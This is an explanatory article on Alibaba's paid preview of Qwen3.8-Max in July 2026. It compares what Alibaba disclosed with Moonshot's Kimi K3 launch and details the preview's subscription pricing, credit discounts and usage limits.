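# Alibaba's Paid Preview of Qwen3.8-Max Before Its Open Weights, July 2026

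## Qwen before July 2026: open small models and closed large ones

Qwen is the family of large language models that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group, has developed since 2023. On 19 July 2026 Alibaba began selling access to a preview of Qwen3.8-Max, a new model in its top tier. It said it would "soon" release the weights, the files that let other people run a model themselves. The order matters because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Alibaba alone set the price, the version and the terms of use until it published the weights, after which anyone with enough hardware could compete with it.

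### Weights, tokens and how free models pay

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights (or parameters), which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, study it and train it further. A model has open weights when its maker lets anyone download them. Alibaba and much of the press loosely call such releases "open source", though the training data and code usually stay private and the licence may restrict use. Most Qwen downloads carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s free Qwen3.5 signals that China’s open-weight AI race is far from*.

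A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and customers don't get its files. People use it through a chat page or through software that sends it requests over an interface called an API. Providers usually bill by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. Alibaba sells this access mainly through Model Studio, a platform in its cloud business. The provider can change a hosted model, its price or its availability.

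Names such as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B describe a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks. The first number is the total parameter count and the number after the "A" is the active part, as heise online's *Qwen3* explains. This model has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion at a time, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*. The active count largely determines how much computing each token needs, while the total determines how much memory the machine needs, because any expert may be needed for the next token. The download is 807 gigabytes, according to *Qwen3.5* by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). That is far too large for a laptop, so open weights at this scale are mainly useful to organisations with servers, including other companies that sell hosted models.

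A company can give a model away and still sell access to it, partly because many customers would rather pay than run servers. Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for download in April 2026 and also sold access to it in Model Studio as qwen3.6-flash, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Wan2.7 Tops Design Arena*. A company can also keep some features for the paid version. On the download page for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, Qwen describes the hosted Qwen3.5-Plus as the corresponding model with "more production features", including built-in tools and a default context window (the most text a model can take into account at once) of one million tokens.

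Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run open Qwen models locally also need cloud computing once they put a product into service (Jordamøn, 2026, *The open-source runway*). On that view, free models serve as advertising for Alibaba's cloud business. By April 2026, Alibaba Cloud counted more than 400 open Qwen models, over a billion downloads and more than 200,000 derivative models.

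But the same download also lets a rival host sell the same model. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an August 2026 article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that few teams can serve a model of several trillion parameters themselves, so developers gain mostly from price competition among hosting companies. That competition costs Alibaba the most on the models that customers would pay most to use.

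### Two tracks

Alibaba already kept some models closed before the Max tier existed. In 2024 it released many sizes of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0 but sold two variants, Qwen Plus and Qwen Turbo, only through its API, according to *More, Better Open Source Options*, also from DeepLearning.AI.

SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba unveils Qwen 2.5-Max AI model, saying it outperforms DeepSeek-V3* (2025) dates the release of the first Max model to 28 January 2025. In its launch post, Qwen described Qwen2.5-Max as a mixture of experts pretrained on over 20 trillion tokens, and offered it through a chat page and an API. The team compared it with DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model. It also compared base models, the versions that exist before a developer trains them to follow instructions, but used only open models from DeepSeek and Meta because it had no access to the base versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and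 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Outsiders likewise had no access to the base version of Qwen2.5-Max. A week later, Alibaba Group called the model "proprietary" in *Alibaba Cloud’s Qwen2.5-Max Secures Top Rankings in Chatbot Arena* (2025).

Before the end of February, however, Alibaba promised to open Qwen2.5-Max. In its announcement of QwQ-Max-Preview, a hosted preview of a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen wrote that an Apache 2.0 release of both QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max was "planned soon". The preview model drafted the post but seems not to have invented the promise. The post includes the model's reasoning, where open-sourcing under Apache 2.0 appears among the points the user wanted covered.

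Qwen did not release the weights of either model. In August 2026 it introduced Qwen3.8 on its GitHub page as the first Max-class model it had opened, which rules out an earlier release. This episode is the closest precedent for July 2026, because Qwen had offered a hosted preview of a model at the top of its range and said the weights would follow "soon".

Alibaba was much more open with its smaller models. On 29 April 2025 it released Qwen3 as eight open models. Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Introduces Qwen3, Setting New Benchmark in Open-Source AI with Hybrid Reasoning* (2025) lists six dense models, which have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and use all of them for every token, and two mixture-of-experts models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters in total. All eight were released under the Apache 2.0 license, according to heise online. People could download the models that day, before API access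 through Model Studio was available.

Alibaba released Qwen3-Max with closed weights on 24 September 2025, according to the entry *Qwen3-Max* in the research group Epoch AI's database of models. The Decoder's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3-Max-Preview, its largest language model yet* reported that Alibaba had first offered a preview through its chat page and API, with more than a trillion parameters and some internal benchmark results. Alibaba had therefore already run a paid preview of a Max model before Qwen3.8-Max.

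For a while, the lead of Alibaba's closed models over its open ones looked short-lived. On 16 February 2026, less than five months after Qwen3-Max, Alibaba released Qwen3.5-397B-A17B under Apache 2.0. Alibaba Cloud reported that the new base model matched the base version of Qwen3-Max at well under half the size. It also compared the finished model with Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the reasoning version. The open model scored 76.4 against 75.3 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and 52.5 against 22.5 on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a computer's command line. It was slightly behind on some other tests, including Humanity's Last Exam (28.7 against 30.2). By Alibaba's own measurements, then, developers could download a model about as good as Qwen3-Max within five months of its release. Alibaba's policy on releasing weights was at its most generous at this point. Seven smaller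 Qwen3.5 models followed by 2 March.

Alibaba offered a narrower range of open models with Qwen3.6 than with Qwen3.5. The largest open Qwen3.5 model had 397 billion parameters, while the largest open Qwen3.6 model had 35 billion. Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus on 2 April 2026 as a hosted model only. In Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.6-Plus to Accelerate Agentic AI Deployment for Enterprises* (2026), the company promised open versions of "selected Qwen3.6 models in developer-friendly sizes". Qwen dates the release of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to 16 April and that of Qwen3.6-27B to 22 April. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was released under Apache 2.0, according to noze's *Qwen3.6*. Qwen's list of open releases has no entry for Qwen3.7, which launched in May, and shows no releases between 22 April and 12 August.

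### What Alibaba published with Qwen3.6-Max-Preview

In April 2026 Alibaba also released a hosted preview of its next Max model. In the launch post, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview*, the company called the model "proprietary" and said it was still developing it and expected later versions to improve. Anyone could try the preview in Qwen Studio, Alibaba's chat site. The post gave developers sample code and the API model name, qwen3.6-max-preview, but described API access as "coming soon" in one paragraph and available in another.

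It also came with numbers. Alibaba published a chart comparing the preview with leading models from other companies, and listed the gains over Qwen3.6-Plus:

- in coding and agentic work (tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps), 9.9 points on SkillsBench, 6.3 on SciCode, 5.0 on NL2Repo and 3.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.0;
- in knowledge, 5.3 points on QwenChineseBench and 2.3 on SuperGPQA;
- in following instructions, 2.8 points on ToolcallFormatIFBench.

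Alibaba also reported the top score on six coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0, SkillsBench, QwenClawBench, QwenWebBench and SciCode. Two of the six are named after Qwen, and Alibaba Cloud elsewhere describes QwenClawBench as an internal benchmark, so first place on those two is weaker evidence. Readers could still see which tests the claim was based on and repeat the public ones through the API. The post did not give a parameter count, a price or the test settings, and it did not suggest that the weights would be released.

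### What Alibaba published with Qwen3.7-Max

Alibaba introduced Qwen3.7-Max on 20 May 2026, with API access again to follow, according to TechNode's *Alibaba introduces Qwen3.7-Max as next-gen AI agent model* (2026). Alibaba again called the model proprietary, but it documented the testing much more fully than before. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7* gives scores on several dozen benchmarks and explains how the team ran many of them. For example, it specifies a five-hour limit for Terminal-Bench 2.0, the processors and memory available, the sampling settings and an average over five runs.

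Such notes matter because an agent's score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives the model tools and runs it through a task. On SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 80.4, against 80.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.6 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On SWE-bench Pro, it scored 60.6, but according to a note, Alibaba had corrected tasks it considered faulty and retested the competing models on the corrected set. The 60.6 is therefore not comparable with scores from the original test. Several of the other benchmarks, including those for web development and office work, were internal to Alibaba.

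Alibaba's main demonstration of Qwen3.7-Max was a single long run in which the model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out one heavy operation on an AI chip. The chip was made by Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head, and the model had not seen it in training. The model was given no hardware manual or example kernels for that chip, only a task description, an existing reference implementation and a script that measured the result. Over about 35 hours it made 1,158 tool calls and tested candidate code 432 times. Its final version ran ten times as fast as the reference, on average across several workloads. Under the same conditions, the Chinese models GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro reached speedups of 7.3, 5.0 and 3.3 times, and Qwen3.6-Plus reached 1.1 times. The result is detailed, but it comes from one demonstration on Alibaba's own hardware, and outsiders had not reproduced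 it. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, DeepLearning.AI's article on the launch, raises the same objection.

Soon afterwards, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.7-Max 56.6 on its Intelligence Index, then a composite of ten tests, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. That was the best score of any Chinese model and placed it fifth or seventh overall, depending on how rivals' reasoning settings are counted. The score isn't comparable with later rankings, because the index had nine components by August, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists Qwen3.7-Max at 47 on that version. The model used about 97 million output tokens to finish the original tests, against an average of 35 million, which raises the bill for users who pay by the token. The API price was $2.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. Alibaba did not disclose the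 parameter count, the architecture or the training data.

Set side by side, the Max launches up to June 2026 look like this:

| Model | Parameter count | Benchmark results at launch | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max, January 2025 | Not given | Yes, against named rivals | Promised in February 2025, not released |
| Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | Over 1 trillion | Yes | Hosted only |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, April 2026 | Not given | Yes, with gains over Qwen3.6-Plus | Hosted only, "proprietary" |
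| Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | Not given | Yes, with test settings | Hosted only, "proprietary" |

The entry for Qwen3-Max is based on Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3-Max*, which also gives a score of 69.6 on SWE-bench Verified and a training total of 36 trillion tokens. All these launches, including the previews, came with benchmarks, but only one came with a parameter count. For the Qwen3.8-Max preview in July 2026, Alibaba gave a parameter count but no benchmarks.

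### Revenue targets and the complaint about closed models

By spring 2026 Alibaba had strong reasons to charge for its best models. In February 2025 it had committed at least RMB 380 billion ($53 billion) to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on both in the previous decade, according to Alibaba Group's *Alibaba to Invest RMB380 billion in AI and Cloud Infrastructure* (2025). In May 2026 Wu told analysts that the company would "overshoot" that figure. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Gains on Quarterly Profit Doubling as CEO Sees Clear AI Returns* gives the period as five years, but Alibaba announced three. The spending already showed in the accounts, with Yicai Global reporting a free cash outflow of RMB 17.3 billion for the quarter, against an inflow of RMB 3.7 billion a year earlier.

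On 19 March 2026, Alibaba set its target of more than $100 billion in revenue from AI and cloud within five years. It disclosed a 67% fall in quarterly profit the same day, the news agency AP reported. Two months later, Alibaba repeated the target in *Alibaba’s Cloud Revenue Growth Accelerates to 40% as AI Strategy Delivers* (2026), specifying that it meant revenue from customers outside the group.

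Alibaba's wording leaves unclear whether $100 billion is a yearly figure or a five-year total, but its other figures suggest it is almost certainly yearly. Alibaba put AI-related revenue at about $5.2 billion a year and at 30% of external cloud revenue, which implies external cloud revenue of about $17 billion a year. Five years at that rate, without growth, would bring in over $85 billion, so a five-year total of $100 billion would be an unambitious target. Reaching $100 billion a year would require growth of about 42% a year for five years. External cloud revenue grew 40% in the March quarter, so Alibaba would have to keep up roughly its current pace until 2031.

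Alibaba Group expected much of this growth to come from selling access to its models. It forecast that this business, which it calls model-as-a-service, would become its largest cloud product. It also expected annual recurring revenue from AI models and applications to pass RMB 10 billion in the June quarter and RMB 30 billion by the end of 2026. In March it had created a group for this business, Alibaba Token Hub, under Wu. The change came days after reports that Junyang Lin, one of its best-known AI researchers, was stepping down, according to Digiday's *Alibaba targets $100B in AI and cloud revenue over 5 years*.

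KrASIA's *Alibaba’s AI cloud gains ask investors to look past profit decline* reports that Wu also said model access carries higher gross margins than renting out infrastructure. This weakens the older argument for free models, because a developer who downloads Qwen and rents Alibaba's servers to run it is a less profitable customer than one who buys tokens.

Qwen3.6-Plus was Alibaba's third closed model in three days. *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit* (Ding, 2026), a Bloomberg report, contrasted this with the practice of DeepSeek and MiniMax, Chinese developers that tend to open their models to win users. Jordamøn's article was subtitled "Alibaba pulls up the ladder". DeepLearning.AI was "saddened" by the turn towards closed weights, but pleased that the lower tiers stayed open. It also noted that Alibaba had begun charging for Qwen Code, its command-line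 coding tool.

Some of this criticism gets the history wrong. Jordamøn dates the closing to September 2025 and calls Qwen3-Max the first major Alibaba model without open weights, but Qwen2.5-Max had been closed since January of that year. The Max tier had never been open, so it did not become closed in 2026. Jordamøn's article also gives an outdated figure of 18% for cloud revenue growth in the last quarter of 2025, whereas the official results from Alibaba Group (2026) show 36%.

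The tier below did change. In February developers could download the model behind Qwen3.5-Plus, but in April they could not download the one behind Qwen3.6-Plus, and the best open Qwen was far smaller. The critics were right about this, as Alibaba's own release list shows. Other Chinese laboratories filled the gap. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, which makes GLM, traded the lead in open weights, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* recounts. Moonshot released Kimi K3, its largest model yet, days before Alibaba showed Qwen3.8-Max.

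## The announcement of 19 July

Alibaba introduced Qwen3.8 on Sunday, 19 July 2026, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's top AI summit. Some reports place the launch at the conference itself, but the wording they quote comes from a post the Qwen team published on X that day. The team said the model has 2.4 trillion parameters and called it "one of the most powerful models available today", according to *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claiming its strength trails only Anthropic’s Fable 5* (Feng, 2026). The team also described it as comparable to the leading frontier models and "second only to Fable 5".

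Claude Fable 5 was then Anthropic's most capable widely released model. By claiming second place behind it, the team put Qwen3.8 ahead of everything from OpenAI and Google, but it didn't name the test behind the ranking or the models it had compared. *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Max预览版，编码能力仅次于Fable 5* (李, 2026), a Chinese trade report published the next day, ranked the model second in coding ability only. The words Feng quotes from the post don't limit the claim to coding.

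Alibaba immediately began selling access to a preview version, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview. SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claims it's second only to Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported that users could reach it through the Token Plan subscription, the coding product Qoder and its office companion QoderWork, at a tenth of the standard price during the trial period. Alibaba described the model as "continuously evolving".

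Qwen3.8 can process images, video and documents as well as text, which no earlier Qwen model with more than a trillion parameters could do. Its lead developer, Shuai Bai, claimed that the model's understanding matches or beats that of leading proprietary systems, according to Constantin (2026), in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model*. Alibaba also said that the model should beat its previous flagship, especially in coding and office work such as full-stack development and data analysis. It gave no figures for either claim.

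Alibaba promised open weights for Qwen3.8. TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) described Qwen3.8 as a forthcoming model and the preview as a separate version already on offer. Alibaba therefore hadn't committed to releasing the exact model its customers were using. While the preview kept changing, there was no final version to release.

### Kimi K3, three days earlier

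Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, had just launched a larger model, Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, accepts images as well as text, and has a context window of one million tokens. Like Alibaba, Moonshot sold hosted access first, offering the model immediately through its own apps and API and promising the weights for later.

Sources disagree on the launch date. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* gives 17 July, while Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) gives 16 July. Moonshot's own blog index and launch post on X confirm the earlier date, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*.

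There is more confusion about when K3 became open. The Beijing government called it the world's largest open-source model on 18 July, and Feng did the same a day later, but the public couldn't yet download it. On its launch page, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI promised the full weights "by July 27, 2026". Axios noted on launch day, in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), that developers could not yet inspect, modify or run the model themselves. Less than two days before the deadline, the model's page on the download site Hugging Face, *Kimi-K3* (2026), still showed a countdown.

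Moonshot met the deadline. LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out* (2026) dates the release to the evening of 26 July in the United States, when it was already 27 July in Beijing. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), is dated 27 July. By Chinese time, the weights came out eleven days after the launch. When Alibaba made its announcement, the public could not download either model.

Moonshot had a practical reason for the gap. It said on the launch page that it was working with inference partners (companies that run models for customers) and the maintainers of open-source software to prepare the release. K3 uses a new form of attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. It didn't work with the usual method of reusing computation when prompts begin with the same text, so Moonshot wrote new code for vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Willison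 (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that on 27 July seven hosting companies were already selling K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. The delay also let Moonshot control access to the model for eleven days. Alibaba gave no reason or end date for its own delay.

Moonshot also published much more evidence on the first day. Its launch page has a 35-row table comparing K3's results with those of five other models, and notes on the harnesses used. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, K3 scored 67.5, against 70.0 for Fable 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed both models overall. By claiming second place for Qwen3.8, Alibaba ranked it above GPT-5.6 Sol and, by implication, above K3.

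Outsiders could find the flaws in Moonshot's table. On launch day Ofir Press, who helped write the coding test ProgramBench, objected that Moonshot had averaged partial progress instead of counting the programs that fully worked. Latent Space's *Kimi K3 2.8T-A50B* (2026) collected reactions saying that this can make a model look more useful than it is. The launch table also gave Fable 5 a score of 84.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 88.3 for K3. Moonshot AI's later model card, *Kimi K3*, lists Fable 5 at 88.0, which cuts K3's lead from 3.7 points to 0.3. Alibaba's ranking came without numbers, so nobody could correct it in this way.

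Outside testers also had results for K3 within hours. Latent Space reported that Artificial Analysis gave it 57 on its Intelligence Index, about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, K3 ranked first for front-end code and ninth for text. No independent leaderboard had scored Qwen3.8 when SiliconANGLE reported the preview.

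### What Alibaba disclosed and left out

Alibaba disclosed the model's total parameter count, which it had kept secret for Qwen3.7-Max, and the types of input the model accepts. Developers could tell from the total that they would need a cluster of servers to run the model. Alibaba left out most of what they would need for other decisions, although Moonshot had omitted some of the same information.

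| Item | Alibaba, 19 July | Moonshot, 16 July |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.4 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Benchmark table | None | 35 rows, five rival models |
| Model card | None | Came with the weights, but the launch page listed known limitations |
| Active parameters | Not given | Not given, only that 16 of 896 experts run |
| Architecture | Not given | Outline, with a full report to follow |
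| Hardware needs | Not given | 64 or more accelerators recommended |
| Standard API price | Not given, only a trial discount | $3 per million input tokens, $15 per million output tokens |
| Licence | Not given | Not given |
| Date for the weights | "Soon" | By 27 July |

The announcement included no benchmark table, which was unusual for a Max launch. Without benchmarks, a team already using Qwen3.7-Max or a rival model couldn't tell from the announcement whether to switch, or for which tasks. It could run its own trial, but the preview was still changing, so the results might not hold a week later.

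A **model card** is a developer's document describing a model's intended use, test settings and known faults. It helps a team decide how closely to supervise the model. Moonshot, for example, warned on K3's launch page that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and that its output may become unstable if the harness doesn't pass its earlier reasoning back to it. A company that lets an agent edit its code needs to know such things beforehand, but users of the Qwen3.8 preview had to discover its faults for themselves.

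Hosting companies need the number of active parameters to estimate how much computation each token takes, and therefore what they could charge. Guesses can be badly wrong. On launch day Latent Space labelled K3 "A50B", meaning 50 billion active parameters, which is roughly 16/896 of the 2.8 trillion total. The model card later gave 104 billion, because the attention layers and some other parts of the network run for every token, whichever experts the model selects. Anyone who had budgeted on the first figure would have underestimated the computation by about half. Alibaba gave its own figure, 95 billion, only at the full launch in August. *Is Alibaba’s Qwen3.8-Max China’s next top AI model?* (Nusca, 2026) covered that launch.

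**Hardware needs.** A company also couldn't decide how many machines to buy or rent. The memory a model needs depends on its total parameter count and how precisely it stores each number. K3 stores most of its weights in four bits each, and its download is 1.56 terabytes. At the same rate, Qwen3.8 would take up about 1.3 terabytes. At two bytes per parameter, which the open Qwen3.5-397B-A17B uses, it would take up about 4.8 terabytes. The smaller size would require 10 of NVIDIA's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, and the larger would require 35, before counting the memory for users' requests.

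The memory needed to serve a request depends partly on the model's type of attention. A layer with full attention keeps data on every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text, while a linear attention layer keeps a summary of fixed size. Without a public design, developers who wanted to feed in whole code repositories couldn't work out how much memory long inputs would need on their own servers, and the maintainers of programs such as vLLM couldn't prepare for the model's architecture.

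The gap also affected researchers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares the share of each model's layers that can use all the preceding text. For K3, the released configuration file gives 24 of 93 layers, or about a quarter, which is also the median of the seven 2026 models the paper covers. For a 2.4-trillion-parameter model previewed on 19 July, evidently Qwen3.8, the paper records only that the attention layout was undisclosed.

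The trial discount helped subscribers, but a start-up planning a product needs to know what each customer will cost once the trial ends. It could estimate this for K3 from the price per token. Alibaba had not announced a standard API price for Qwen3.8, so the start-up could only guess, perhaps from the price of Qwen3.7-Max.

A company's right to use an open-weight model commercially depends on the licence. For Kimi K2 in 2025, for example, Moonshot had asked only that very large commercial users display the model's name. But for K3, as Willison explains, a company that sells access to models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Moonshot hadn't mentioned this condition on the launch page. Developers could hope that Alibaba would use Apache 2.0, as it had for most open Qwen models, but a hosting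 company couldn't safely plan a service on that assumption.

Alibaba said the weights would come "soon" but gave no date. That made it harder for companies that wanted to run the model on their own servers, for instance to keep their data private, to decide whether to wait or adopt something else. Moonshot had made that decision fairly easy by setting a deadline. Companies also had reason to doubt Alibaba's "soon", because Qwen had used the same word about Qwen2.5-Max and never released that model's weights. Constantin's article described the new weights as "still weeks away", but Alibaba had given no such estimate. On 21 July TechNode still listed the release schedule among the missing details, along with the architecture, training data and benchmark results.

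These omissions mattered most to buyers who had to commit money or engineering time. Someone with a Token Plan subscription could try the preview on a few tasks and stop if it did badly. A hosting company could plan very little without knowing the hardware requirements, the licence and the release date.

### Investors, the press and developers

Alibaba's shares rose by as much as 5.4% on Monday, 20 July, Constantin reported. That was the day's peak, so it is weak evidence of what investors thought the model was worth. The rise came before anyone had published a benchmark.

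The English-language technology press was more sceptical. The full headline of Constantin's article followed Alibaba's claim with "It has shown no proof". SiliconANGLE warned business customers that the comparison with Fable 5 was Alibaba's alone, and noted that Qwen3.7-Max, the last ranked Qwen model, was well down the list on LMArena, where Fable 5 was first. It said benchmarks and the promised weights would settle the question. Benchmarks from Alibaba would have helped, but independent testers could also have checked the claim through a hosted model, as they had with K3. The weights mattered more to developers who wanted to run or modify the model.

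李 was much more enthusiastic, and placed Qwen3.8 in a busy month for Chinese models of this size. DeepSeek was reportedly about to release the full version of its V4 model. MiniMax was reportedly preparing M3 Pro, with 2.5 to 3 trillion parameters, and planning to release its weights too. If those reports were right, Alibaba's promise departed from its own practice with Max models but was fairly normal among its Chinese competitors.

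Demand for such models was already high. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of K3's launch because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American. Subscriptions were closed at Moonshot, Alibaba's closest rival, when Alibaba released its discounted preview.

For developers, the new part of the announcement was the prospect of an open Max model. SiliconANGLE noted that Alibaba's earlier open releases had helped Qwen build one of the largest developer followings of any Chinese model family. In July, developers still couldn't download a Max model and could try Qwen3.8 only through the hosted preview.

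## Using the preview: price, access and limits

From 19 July until the morning of 3 August 2026, developers could use Qwen3.8-Max-Preview only through a subscription. Alibaba Cloud's *阿里云百炼计费CodingPlan按调用次数、TokenPlan按Credits、按量计费计费方式解析* compares the three ways customers can normally pay for models. The default is to pay per token. Token Plan deducts credits from a quota, and Coding Plan counts calls to the model. Alibaba sold the preview through Token Plan and Qoder, which has its own plans and credits.

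### Access through Qoder

Qoder was the easier way to access the preview. Developers updated the software, logged in and picked Qwen3.8-Max-Preview from a list of models. According to Qoder (2026), a first login started a 14-day trial of the Pro plan with 300 credits, so newcomers could test the model without paying. They needed a paid plan once the trial or its credits ran out. The discount applied automatically to individual, team and enterprise plans.

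The preview was available in Qoder's code editor, JetBrains plug-in, command-line tool, cloud agents, and mobile and web apps. Alibaba also named QoderWork in its announcement, but Qoder's list of eligible products omits it and includes the similarly named QoderWake. However, Qoder also said the night discount covered its whole product family.

### Access through Token Plan

Token Plan took more setting up but let developers keep their existing tools. Qwen Cloud's *AI token subscriptions*, which describes the plan as Alibaba sold it outside China in June, gives three steps:

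1. Subscribe on the Token Plan page.
2. Copy the plan's API key, a secret code that identifies the customer, and its base URL, the web address to which a tool sends requests.
3. Enter both in a compatible tool and choose a model, in this case qwen3.8-max-preview.

Alibaba provided one address for tools that use OpenAI's API format and another for tools that use Anthropic's. Developers could run the model in tools including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, OpenCode, Kilo Code, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, as well as Alibaba's own Qwen Code and Qoder. Ordinary pay-per-token keys didn't work with these addresses, and Qwen Cloud's *FAQ* describes mismatched keys and addresses as a common cause of failed connections.

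Qwen Code's settings for the preview also gave developers some of the technical details missing from the announcement. They specified a one-million-token context window and a thinking mode, as Maren (2026) noted in *Qwen3.8 Max Preview API* the day after the launch. Maren cautioned that these were one tool's settings and that Alibaba had not yet published a full specification.

Token Plan had a Personal Edition for individuals and a Team Edition that companies bought by the seat. *Qwen3.8-Max pricing* (Samiadjie, 2026) lists the Personal prices in China on 20 July as 39, 139 and 499 yuan a month. *How to access Qwen 3.8 Max* (Adi, 2026) gives the dollar prices as of 3 August. The Team prices for June come from Qwen Cloud.

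| Edition and tier | Monthly price outside China | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Lite | $6 | 2,500 per 7 days, at most 700 in 5 hours |
| Personal Standard | $18 | 10,000 per 7 days, at most 3,000 in 5 hours |
| Personal Pro | $68 | 40,000 per 7 days, at most 12,000 in 5 hours |
| Team Standard, per seat | $30 in June, $20 on 3 August | 25,000 per month |
| Team Pro, per seat | $100 in June, $75 on 3 August | 100,000 per month |
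| Team Max, per seat | $200 | 250,000 per month |

Personal credits were cheaper than team credits for anyone who used them all. A Lite subscriber in China who exhausted every weekly quota got about 10,700 credits in 30 days, at about 3.6 yuan per thousand. The Standard team seat cost 150 yuan on promotion, or 6 yuan per thousand credits. But a team member could spend the month's credits in one week, while a Personal subscriber lost the quota for any week they took off. Companies could also buy a shared package of 625,000 credits for $700 to cover members who ran out.

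Alibaba later made the Personal Edition more generous. It dropped the weekly quota on 22 September, and in November a Lite subscriber got 20,000 credits a month for the same 39 yuan, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Overview* of that edition.

It was hard to tell in advance how much work a credit would buy. Alibaba sets the charge for each request according to the model, the number of tokens, the thinking mode and any tools the model uses. Adi complained that the rates were not public and that Alibaba's only worked example was for an older model, qwen3.6-plus. In that example, a request uses 3.18 credits:

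- 1.67 for 8,349 new input tokens;
- 0.82 for 40,794 cached tokens, which the system has processed before and can partly reuse;
- 0.69 for 573 output tokens.

That works out to about 200 credits per million new input tokens, 20 per million cached tokens and 1,200 per million output tokens. Preview users had no such example, so they couldn't budget for a month of work before subscribing. After making a request, they could look up its cost in their account.

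### The meaning of "10% of the standard price"

The discount reduced the number of credits a task consumed but not the subscription fee. There was no published price per token.

Qoder gives each model a multiplier, and a task's cost is its base number of credits times that multiplier. The preview's standard multiplier was 0.5. During the promotion Qoder lowered it to 0.05 by day, a tenth of the standard rate, and to 0.01 at night, a fiftieth. Take a task that would use 100 credits before the multiplier:

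| Period (UTC+8, Beijing and Singapore time) | Multiplier | Cost of the task | Such tasks covered by a 300-credit trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rate | 0.5 | 50 credits | 6 |
| Day, 08:00 to 22:00 | 0.05 | 5 credits | 60 |
| Night, 22:00 to 08:00 | 0.01 | 1 credit | 300 |

Some tasks cost more than this, because Qoder charged regular rates for its Experts mode and for some calls to sub-agents, helper programs that handle part of a task. If 20 of the 100 base credits went on such calls at a multiplier of 0.5, the task would cost 10.8 credits at night instead of 1. Users of these features got much less than the advertised 98% discount.

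Token Plan had a similar discount. Adi reports that the preview used credits at 10% of the normal rate, with a further 80% off at night. The night discount applied only to the Personal Edition and brought the rate down to 2%, not the roughly 0.2% that Samiadjie gave.

None of this gave developers an API price. Maren warned them not to multiply an assumed token price by 0.05, because a Qoder credit measures use of the product and one task may involve many calls to a model. The "standard price" was at first only a reference figure, since the model was new and nobody had yet paid the full rate of 0.5. Qoder did charge that rate for the production model from 3 August, so the reference price was genuine.

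The cheapest hours fell during the working day in the United States, the home market of OpenAI and Anthropic. The lowest rate applied at night in Beijing and Singapore, which was 07:00 to 17:00 on the US West Coast and 10:00 to 20:00 on the East Coast. A developer in San Francisco who worked from nine to five paid the lowest rate all day. The cheap period began at 15:00 in Britain and 16:00 in central Europe. Qoder presented the offer as a way to use off-peak computing capacity and said the model was identical at all hours.

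On 20 July, Maren found the discount's end date listed as undecided. Qoder later set it at 10:00 on 3 August (UTC+8) and reserved the right to change or stop the offer at any time.

### Limits on use

The preview had no ordinary pay-per-token API, so a software company couldn't build it into a product and pay for whatever its customers used. When a Token Plan customer's credits ran out, service stopped until the quota reset or the customer bought more.

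Reports that Alibaba banned automated use are correct for Token Plan. Qwen Cloud's terms from May and June limit the plan to interactive use in compatible tools and prohibit automated scripts and application back ends (the server software behind an app or website). Alibaba could suspend the subscription or cancel the key of anyone who broke the rule. The November version of Alibaba Cloud's *Token Plan FAQ* states that the Personal Edition's ban also covers batch scripts and scheduled background jobs.

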